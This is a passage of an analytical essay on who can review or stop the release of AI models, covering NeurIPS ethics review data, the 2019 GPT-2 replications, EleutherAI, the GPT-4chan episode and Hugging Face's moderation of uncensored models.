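In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist of questions about reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society, and they gained the power to reject a paper for ethical reasons. A Code of Ethics followed in 2023. The checklist is still compulsory, and NeurIPS rejects papers without it before review. But in its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This encourages authors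 to be honest, but it also lets them admit to a problem without fixing it.

A paper goes to the ethics reviewers if an ordinary reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the reviewers, flags a possible violation of the code. The ethics reviewers are volunteers who take up to five papers each. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) ask them to judge whether the concern is valid, whether the authors have done enough about it and what else the authors could do, but do not ask them to test the model. The authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair then take the comments into account. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS's *Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026) describes such rejections as rare and reserved for gross violations, and adds that the conference invited the authors in past cases to revise and resubmit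 their papers.

The most complete results are from 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes for ethical reasons, and that all eight eventually got in. The conference rejected another paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. The latest published counts, which don't include outcomes, appear to be those in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023).

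| Year | Main-track submissions | Flagged | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 (3.5%) | No totals |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 (3.2%) | No totals |

The 2022 figure is uncertain, because that year's ethics chairs had put it at 419. Their *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) also gives partial outcomes for the separate datasets and benchmarks track. Reviewers there flagged 81 papers, and the ethics review confirmed problems in 31. The chairs found the problems in four cases severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but they left the decision to the people running the track.

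The main track grew to 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 of them. Rejections on ethical grounds are rare at other conferences too. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, reviewers flagged 391 papers in 2024 and the ethics committee recommended rejecting four, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

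Flags are also a poor guide to which papers have problems. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the flags weren't random, but whether a paper was flagged depended mostly on who read it. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both saw a problem in 39 percent of cases, neither did in about 35 percent, and they disagreed in the rest. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

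### What a late review can change

By the time a paper reaches NeurIPS, the team has chosen the data, trained the model and run most of the experiments. In 2026 the main ethics review took place from July 6 to 20, with an emergency period until mid-August. NeurIPS lets authors post the paper publicly under their own names before then, and nothing stops them from posting the weights too. Under the Code of Ethics, authors should add safeguards when they release models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before they get access. But if a team put its weights online in April, people could have been copying them for three months before an ethics reviewer recommended safeguards. NeurIPS can reject the paper or revoke it after publication, but the model will still be available.

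A review at this stage could still affect a team's next version of the work. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for this effect at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged between 2022 and 2026, that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later reappeared elsewhere. They compared the two versions of each paper to see what the authors had done about the concern.

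Nishi and colleagues found no relevant change in 217 papers, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed how they discussed the problem. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, had new methods or procedures. Some of those authors had, for example, removed information that identified people or obtained approval from an ethics board. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper had been rejected and they were writing for a different conference.

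The 17 percent may understate how often flags work. The study could not include projects that the authors abandoned because of a flag, or papers that ICLR accepted, where the reviewers had the most influence. Some flags were also probably mistaken, and the authors were right to ignore them. But even if a third were mistaken, roughly the share of NeurIPS papers in which neither ethics reviewer saw a problem, and every change responded to a justified flag, only about a quarter of the justified flags would have led to a change in the research.

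Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. NeurIPS currently tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, because they might reveal who wrote it. An independent ethics reviewer could check the old concern without passing on the rest of the file. This would take fairly little work and would stop authors from avoiding a concern by submitting to a different conference. Nishi and colleagues also suggest that teams should have to make an early ethics submission, while they can still change their data and experiments, in order to submit the full paper later. That would bring conferences closer to Stanford's model, but it would take much more work, and many teams don't know where they will publish when they start a project. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024)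 warns that even adding a step to the existing process can delay decisions and invite abuse.

### Are the statements just box-ticking?

Critics say researchers write whatever will satisfy the form and then carry on as before. There is a good deal of evidence for this at conferences. *Atomist or Holist* (2022) generally favours impact statements but lists a lack of guidance, unclear purpose and institutional pressure among their problems. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors responded to only 31 percent of the ethics reviews they received. Reviewers can be just as perfunctory. In 2022, they flagged more than 112 papers without giving a reason. The resubmissions to other venues suggest many authors treat an ethical objection as a problem with the text.

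Stanford's process has some of the same problems. One engineer who had to reply to the panel twice called the last round "busy work", because the questions were never going to change the design. In 14 of the 35 seed proposals, applicants used the statement to discuss issues the IRB already covers, such as participants' consent.

Some researchers did think harder because they knew someone would read what they wrote. Another Stanford engineer described a team that spent two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. The toxicity researchers found the most serious risk in their project while filling in the form. NeurIPS would publish the eight conditionally accepted papers only if the researchers addressed the ethics reviewers' concerns.

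In most of these cases the authors still needed something from whoever read the statement, and could still change the work. A checklist attached to a finished paper seldom meets both conditions. The box-ticking criticism therefore seems largely right about the NeurIPS checklist and only partly right about the ESR. But the evidence for Stanford's review is weaker. Much of it comes from asking grant recipients what they thought of the review, whereas the case against conference flags comes from comparing hundreds of documents. If someone compared the ESR's promised safeguards with what the projects eventually released, the results might be less favorable.

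The organisers of the NeurIPS review would add that they meant it to educate people rather than police them. Researchers who have answered the same questions for several years may choose different projects, and comparing two versions of one paper would not detect that change. The hope is reasonable, but neither NeurIPS nor its critics have measured whether this happens.

### Who needs the money or the publication

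A reviewer who controls funding has influence at the right time, but only over people who need that funding. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection that the ESR threatens academic freedom by saying that a researcher who fails the review can look for funding elsewhere. Someone with a dangerous project can do the same, and a professor may be able to pay for fine-tuning out of an ordinary lab budget without applying for a grant. If the NSF adopted a similar review, it would reach academics across the United States, but not startups with private investors. The ESR's organisers also intended to ask for yearly updates, which would help when a project changes along the way, as the Zurich experiment did.

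The NeurIPS ethics review reaches more kinds of researchers than Stanford's funding review. Startups and independent researchers can submit papers to NeurIPS, and its Code of Ethics applies to them as it does to universities. If they study human participants and have no ethics board, NeurIPS asks them to arrange an equivalent informal review, for instance by their peers. But the conference can only withhold publication. It rejects about three-quarters of submissions anyway, so authors are used to rejection, and they can usually try another conference.

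Suppose the professor from the earlier example, who fine-tunes a model on methods for attacking industrial control systems, applies to HAI for funding. The panel would almost certainly ask about misuse before the training began, and could recommend against the grant if the answers were poor. If the professor funds the work another way and submits a paper to NeurIPS, the first outside question about misuse might come from a reviewer months after the weights went online, or might never come if nobody flags the paper. Neither group would review the work of a hobbyist who trains the same model at home and uploads it without writing a paper.

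## The 2019 copies of GPT-2 and review by persuasion

A hobbyist who needs neither a grant nor a publication can still ask for a review. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, believed he had copied the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was holding back as too risky. He gave the public 25 days to persuade him not to release it, and he was persuaded after seven. In August a team at Brown University released a copy of the same model without asking anyone whether they should.

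### A model released in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, which was unusual then, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, so it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew that other researchers could copy the model, but it hoped that few would at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

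*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the next nine months. The company released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and arranged for four outside research groups to study the risks. One group, at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another, at Cornell, asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI gave the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The outside groups were advisers, and OpenAI made the decision itself.

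### The student who asked for objections

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) says he did the work in about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent €600–800 of his own money. He had never used this type of model before. The expensive part was the computing, which Google provided free through a programme for researchers, "without requiring any kind of rigorous, formal qualifications". Like the Stanford institute that withholds grants until applicants have been through an ethics review, Google could have asked what Leahy meant to do with the model before lending him the hardware, but it seems not to have made that a condition.

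Leahy announced on June 6 that he would release the model on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a companion essay of about 11,000 words, he argued that people would have to learn to cope with machine-written falsehoods anyway, and that releasing the model might make them start sooner. He asked readers to send counterarguments and said he would retract anything they showed to be wrong.

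Many, perhaps most, of the people who replied supported the release. OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, and he spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. They told him how much internal discussion had preceded OpenAI's decision and what governments might do with such a model. He found this reassuring but still intended to publish.

Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind with an argument that hardly depended on GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would someday build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. If outsiders overrode a developer's caution whenever they disagreed with it, developers would learn that by delaying they would lose their lead and achieve nothing. On June 13 Leahy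 published *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, in which he stood by most of his original essay but said he would not release the model.

The model was also poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), published the same day, gives its perplexity on three standard tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Leahy's model scored 109 on the LAMBADA test, where GPT-2 scored 8.6. On the other two tests, it scored 44 to GPT-2's 19 and 202 to GPT-2's 37. Leahy thought it probably wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had let training data leak into his earlier tests and had taken his published samples from a half-trained version. OpenAI helped him discover how weak the model was, so the outside attention corrected a factual mistake as well as influencing the decision.

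The case is weaker evidence for the power of persuasion because Leahy knew, when he announced his refusal, that he was withholding a bad copy. He did think it could save somebody computing time in building a better one, and he decided not to fix its faults even though he thought that would be easy. But it's impossible to know whether he would have withheld a model that worked.

Nobody who argued with Leahy had any power over him. They had a chance to persuade him because he announced the plan before acting on it, set a date that left time for replies, and cared what critics thought. It also mattered that the announcement was public, since Shlegeris reportedly said later that he would not have got in touch if Leahy had raised the matter privately. Critics have no such chance when a team uploads its model before writing about it, or when it regards them as rivals.

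### The Brown release

In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 and that none had released a full-size model. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown, and two colleagues put a full-size copy online.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training the model from scratch cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and that slower hardware would have been considerably cheaper. Their computing, like Leahy's, came from Google's research programme. They thanked Google and noted that its support did not mean it endorsed their views. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model whose developers were also withholding the largest versions. The copy's perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most datasets.

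The two students argued for release because OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and they had just copied it with no experience of language modelling. They said an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same, so secrecy would not stop anyone determined to have the model. It would mainly keep the model from people working on defences, who needed large language models because these were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. Cohen later told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

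The Brown team tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer. Leahy spoke with three OpenAI staff for an hour. It is unclear whether anyone asked the Brown team to wait, or whether they would have listened. Solaiman and colleagues concede that OpenAI was "largely unable" to find out the status of other replication efforts. OpenAI explained that such conversations meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to approach.

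Gokaslan and Cohen were right about GPT-2, and OpenAI came close to agreeing with them in November, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" no longer worked because the company had already described the model and released smaller versions. But Shlegeris's argument concerned later and more dangerous models, so the price of copying GPT-2 doesn't refute it. Following his argument did mean losing research in 2019 for the sake of a habit that might not last. There was some sign that the habit was forming, since Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and Grover's developers all kept their larger models back that year.

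Copying was also harder than the Brown post suggests. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but his model still failed. A sum of $50,000 is small for a government or a company, but in 2019 it would have put off most spammers, who no longer had to pay it once the Brown team had published the weights.

### One refusal among several teams

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, had already described the general problem. Suppose that several teams could each take some step, such as releasing a model. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do harm, and each of N teams has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

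P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The least cautious team decides for all of them, even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The table shows the result for two values of p.

| Teams able to release | Each errs with probability 20% | Each errs with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |

If five teams each have a 20 percent chance of error, the probability of a harmful release is 67 percent. It falls only to 59 percent if a critic persuades one team to refuse, but to 41 percent if all five become more careful and halve their chance of error. So Leahy's refusal could do little to keep a full-size copy off the internet, and it delayed one by about two months at most. It could have done more by making other teams cautious, which was the effect Shlegeris wanted.

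The formula assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. Teams that read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one of them errs. More importantly, the formula applies only if the release is harmful. If release is a good idea, having many teams is an advantage, because only one has to see that.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that teams share their evidence and reasoning before acting, as Leahy did. If they can't, each team should require stronger evidence of benefit the more teams there are. In a worked example, each of four teams should act only if the apparent benefit is a full standard deviation above zero, whereas a lone team could act on any apparent benefit. Teams can also defer to a group or institution, even if they privately disagree with its decision. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom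 and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour such conformity. Conformity would have held back a lone researcher who was right when everyone else was wrong.

### EleutherAI's case for release

A year later, in July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to copy and publicly release GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had also kept closed. According to EleutherAI (2021), they started with computing power that Google was still lending Leahy from the GPT-2 project. They released the GPT-Neo models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021, then GPT-J with 6 billion and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion.

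The group gave its reasons in *Why Release A Large Language Model?*, an EleutherAI post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy. The post argues that some safety research, such as work on what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and that researchers without much money had no access to those of large models. GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, so a model of that size was probably safe to study. The post also contends that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that making a known design bigger would work. Well-funded groups in several countries were already building their own models. On disinformation, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with instead of banning.

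The 99 percent is a guess, and it depends on another guess in the same post, that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors cause nearly all the harm. If so, letting a small-time fraudster download a model hardly matters, since the serious attackers will have one anyway. But the companies and institutes that EleutherAI listed had mostly trained large models without releasing them. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that each of the group's main models was the largest publicly available one of its kind when it came out. That suggests the volunteers gave ordinary people access to such models sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

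Leahy's two decisions are less contradictory than they look. He had never accepted that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous, only that overriding OpenAI would set a bad example. By the time he spoke to VentureBeat about EleutherAI, he thought cheap, convincing text was inevitable "whether we release a model or not". But the concern about setting a bad example applied to GPT-3 at least as well as to GPT-2, and the post on releasing it does not address that concern.

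EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Later it worked on keeping dangerous material out of training data. But its review was internal. Phang and colleagues say the group gave serious thought to its major releases and otherwise relied on "community norms". Anyone could join the Discord server and object, but no outsider could stop a release except, in practice, CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied hardware for the largest model. CoreWeave's agreement with the volunteers called for them to publish the weights.

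### Later judgments of the caution

In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By then the Brown copy had been online for more than two months. If that release caused no visible harm either, this is more likely because GPT-2 was too weak to be of much use to criminals than because OpenAI's delay had protected anyone.

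Later writers have mostly viewed staged release more favorably than the choice of GPT-2 as the model to try it on. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends outside audits during a staged release. It also proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release, but also that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.

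In 2024, Clark, one of the three people who had tried to persuade Leahy, compared the decision to a trader's problem, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that training a model of GPT-2's class then cost about $20.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) treats GPT-2 as the standard example of delay as a policy and asks whom such a delay affects. In Commey's model, withholding slows down only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. His baseline assumes that skilled attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43. A year after a developer decides to withhold a model, 61 percent of the attackers would have an equivalent but only 50 percent of the defenders, so release would have helped the defenders more. Commey stresses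 that this doesn't settle the matter, because release also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute. Solaiman and colleagues had likewise expected their staging to affect mainly people with few or moderate skills, and Cohen complained that it would delay defenders too.

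## GPT-4chan and what model hosts can refuse

Once EleutherAI had published GPT-J, anyone could build on it. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He called the result GPT-4chan, let it post on the same board as if it were human, and put the weights on Hugging Face. He didn't need anyone's approval to train the model or let it post, but to put the weights on Hugging Face he needed a model host, a company that stores and distributes models. A model host can refuse, whereas the people who argued with Leahy in 2019 could only try to persuade him.

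### What Kilcher built

The work took about three months, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient, and used a public collection of posts from 2016 to 2019. Kilcher's bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. Many users were confused at first, but the bots posted so often that people worked out what they were. On June 3, 2022, Kilcher released a video about the project, the model's weights, the code to run it on a server and a website where anyone could try it, but not the code for the bots. The model's documentation strongly recommended against real-world use without strict limits, although Kilcher had just used it to post on a public forum.

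The bots were an experiment on people who had not agreed to it, as in Zurich. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, said no ethics board would have passed it. Kilcher's defenders replied that research ethics did not apply to a YouTube video, though he had originally meant to write a paper. Hugging Face could decide only whether to distribute the model, and had no control over what the bots did on 4chan.

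### Four days of open downloads

Lewis Tunstall, who worked at Hugging Face, said that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, but that a feature for restricting access was not ready. "We probably should have asked him to delay the release," Tunstall added. Hugging Face therefore knew about the model beforehand and could have refused to host it, but did not. Outsiders with the power to refuse rarely know about a hobby project before its release.

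Much of the argument took place on the model's page. In the thread *Decision to Post*, KCramer accepted that someone might train a model on 4chan data but asked why Kilcher had let GPT-4chan publish 30,000 unfiltered posts. Oakden-Rayner, replying there, wanted a registration system like those for sensitive medical data, in which researchers describe their project and sign an agreement before they get access. Kilcher asked for an "actual, concrete instance of harm" that GPT-4chan made possible and older public models did not.

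Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then explained that after "a lot of internal debate" the company would keep the model up if its documentation and video clearly warned about its problems and the tool for trying it in a browser stayed off. Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought the model could help researchers study toxic data and expose weaknesses in existing tests. GPT-4chan had scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov points out that these models all did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning on almost anything might have raised the score by making the answers more random.

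Other users objected that switching off the browser tool wouldn't stop someone from downloading the model and automating it, which they saw as the real danger. They also asked why the model should stay open while the company was still building a way to restrict it. Hugging Face's engineers rushed out a first version of restricted access, or "gating", by June 7, as Fortune (2022) reported, and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards the company disabled downloads. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and a user in KCramer's thread had posted a link to a copy of the weights on the Internet Archive.

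### The open letter and Kilcher's defence

On June 21 two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By July 5, 360 people had signed it, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. They objected to Kilcher's use of the model to post deceptively on a board that others had linked to white-supremacist violence, and said his actions deserved censure.

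Kilcher gave his main defence before the letter appeared. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that 4chan's users expected both bots and very bad language. On Twitter he argued that he had not made hate bots easier to build, because he had withheld the posting code and most sites block automated posts. He also condemned the transphobic abuse that Oakden-Rayner received after criticising him.

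His argument about marginal risk has some merit. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were both public, so a capable programmer could have repeated the fine-tuning. But as Kurenkov argues in The Gradient, the finished weights saved others that work, and the lack of documented harm within a few days of release proved very little. The letter came two weeks after Hugging Face had restricted the model, too late to affect this release, so it could at most discourage someone else from a similar one.

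### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face now has a content policy that covers models as well as text and images. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, the policy bans all sexual material involving minors and anything that breaks the law. It also bans sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. Before uploading anything that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain to its legal department.

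The uploader first decides whether a model meets these rules. Hugging Face acts on models without safeguards only when users report them, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). It then considers the context of each case, as it describes in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

Hugging Face rushed out gating for GPT-4chan and now offers it for every model. According to its *Gated models* page, gating is off unless the model's author turns it on. To get the files, users must then share their username and email address, and the author can ask further questions. A careful author can screen users this way, but Hugging Face's gating involves no vetting of the author. Two later remakes of GPT-4chan show how much depends on the uploader. The page for frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* offers access only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams, while a user called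 v2ray published a similar model, *GPT4chan-8B*, under a permissive licence.

Enforcement is uneven. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the policy. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. In 2026 an account that had published 936 repackaged models without safeguards disappeared from the site. It is unclear whether Hugging Face banned the account or its owner deleted it.

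### How much there is to review

Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The study counts at most one download per user, model and day, and ignores downloads of models more than a year old to exclude old software that fetches the same files automatically. By that measure, models from people with no listed affiliation received 38.7 percent of all downloads, more than models from any single country's organisations. A host that watched only big companies' models would therefore miss much of what people download.

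Few uploaders describe their models' risks. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) scanned the documentation of 456,545 usable models as of June 2024, ignoring sections that held only placeholder text. They found test results for 15.9 percent of the models and a description of risks or limitations for 2.2 percent, or about 10,000 models. Individuals had uploaded nearly 88 percent of all the models scanned. Among 789 models in a public performance ranking, the higher scorers were less likely to document risks, even after the researchers allowed for size, team and popularity. The scan shows only whether uploaders filled in the section, so some of the descriptions may be of little use, and some uploaders may have tested for risks without writing about it.

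Other users don't review most models either. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the public discussions of 1.12 million models and found that only 8.5 percent had received a comment or a suggested change. GPT-4chan drew critics within hours because Kilcher had a large audience, but a model that nobody looks at won't be reported.

Two studies count the language models that answer requests most commercial models would refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. Lin and colleagues use a broader definition that includes some models that never had safeguards, such as GPT-J.

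| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models found on Hugging Face | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | 11,598 |
| Period | January 2024 to early March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| How the researchers found them | Keyword searches and the pages of prolific uploaders | Mainly keyword searches |
| How they classified them | GPT-5 judged each candidate | Software traced links to known models and training data |
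| Checks | No comparison with human judgments | Tests of 84 models, all of which proved uncensored |

The two totals are close by coincidence. Both probably undercount the models on the site, because searches miss those with uninformative names, though GPT-5 may also have wrongly included some. The growth is clearer than the exact totals. Makers published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, when someone released a tool that automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

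Not all of these models serve harmful ends. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications built on them and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues consider uploading such models a violation of Hugging Face's policy and note that only 16.5 percent of those they found carried its "Not For All Audiences" label. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that uploaders can add that label themselves, so moderators may have looked at fewer than 16.5 percent of the models.

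### Why a host cannot test each upload

Lin and colleagues considered running Hugging Face's models to see what they would do, but decided that this was infeasible. In June 2024 the site had about 700,000 models, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so installing them all on one machine would have taken at least 13 years. It would be more feasible for a host to check only new uploads. By August 2025 the total had reached 1.88 million, a rise of about 2,700 a day. At ten minutes each, 19 machines could install each day's uploads. The largest models would need far more time and better hardware, but a company of Hugging Face's size could probably manage the installation step.

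Moderators find it harder to know what to look for in a model than in a post. They can't read a file of several billion numbers and see that it produces malware, so they have to question the model, and questions about hate speech won't show whether it can help with hacking. A model may also pass every test and become dangerous only after someone fine-tunes it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists large-scale testing as an unsolved problem, because there are so many models, their designs differ and new ones arrive constantly. Adversarial fine-tuning would be especially expensive to repeat for every upload, and the original developer is better placed to do it.

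A host could instead select which models to examine. Searching for suspicious words is a crude way to do this. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that more than 29,000 image and video models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another host, matched terms associated with sexual abuse imagery, but the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe plenty of harmless models. The software that Lin and colleagues built is more accurate because it also uses information about which models and data an upload came from. On a set of models that people had already labelled, it was right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for keywords. At that error rate, it would still make about 23,000 mistakes across 2 million models, so people would have to check the results. An uploader could also avoid detection by leaving the model's origins out of its description.

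### What copies do to a removal

After Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, the documentation for GPT-4chan support in text-generation-webui, a program for running models at home, listed other places to get the files. Some of the copies were torrents, which no single company can take down because people who already have the files send pieces directly to those who want them, without a central store.

Most copies are more ordinary, made by volunteers who compress models to run on home computers and publish the smaller versions under their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original model without refusals. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Most users will hardly notice if a host removes only the original.

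But many of the copies are on Hugging Face too. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services, followed links from CivArchive, an index of archived models that publishes no takedown procedure. The links led to 3,820 model files in 942 collections on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Software can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but compressing a model changes its fingerprint. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Action against a few accounts could therefore remove many copies, but it could also remove many other models. One of the three accounts belongs to a student who has repackaged more than 26,000 models, and only 6 percent of them are uncensored.

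Removing a model can also work by making it less convenient to install. Of the applications that 10a Labs examined, 43 percent referred to Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command, and 14 percent to direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications rose as Ollama matured, before the surge in new models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install. If the easy sources dropped a model, some developers would choose another, but a determined attacker would look for the torrent.

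### Other companies that can refuse

Many small teams train models on machines rented from cloud companies. These companies can refuse a customer or end a contract, but they usually see how much computing a customer uses, not what the model is being trained to do. A fine-tuning run is also small enough to look like ordinary work. A cloud company may even have an interest in the model being published, as CoreWeave did with EleutherAI's largest model. Someone who fine-tunes a small model at home doesn't need a cloud company.

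Paid fine-tuning services can inspect more than model hosts can. The customer sends in training examples, and the company trains a closed model on its own servers and keeps the weights. It can review the examples before training and reject them, and it can shut the model down later. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably detect disguised harmful examples. Innocent examples can also serve a bad purpose. The Zurich team fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, so it must have used a service of this kind. A reviewer who looked at the training data would have seen persuasive Reddit comments and no sign of the planned deception.

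Payment companies can put pressure on any host that needs to collect money. Civitai, which mostly hosts image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media reported that it did so under pressure from payment processors, after users had made non-consensual pornography with such models. Before the ban took effect, users organised on Discord to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Yet *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had compared the two companies' rules and found that only Hugging Face explicitly prohibited models of identifiable people without their consent. Payment companies had no similar leverage over the hobbyists who uploaded the models, because they gave the files away.

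### Should hosts be the reviewers?

During the GPT-4chan dispute, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Oakden-Rayner proposed that Hugging Face, as the "model custodian", set up an ethics review process. A host has advantages that universities and conferences lack. It receives the file before the public does, whether the uploader is a professor, a startup or a teenager, and whether or not the uploader wants a grant or a publication. It can also act quickly. Hugging Face built and applied a new access control within four days of Kilcher's release, while the academics' letter took 18 days. If Hugging Face had asked him to wait those four days, as Tunstall later wished it had, the new control could have applied to the 1,400 downloads.

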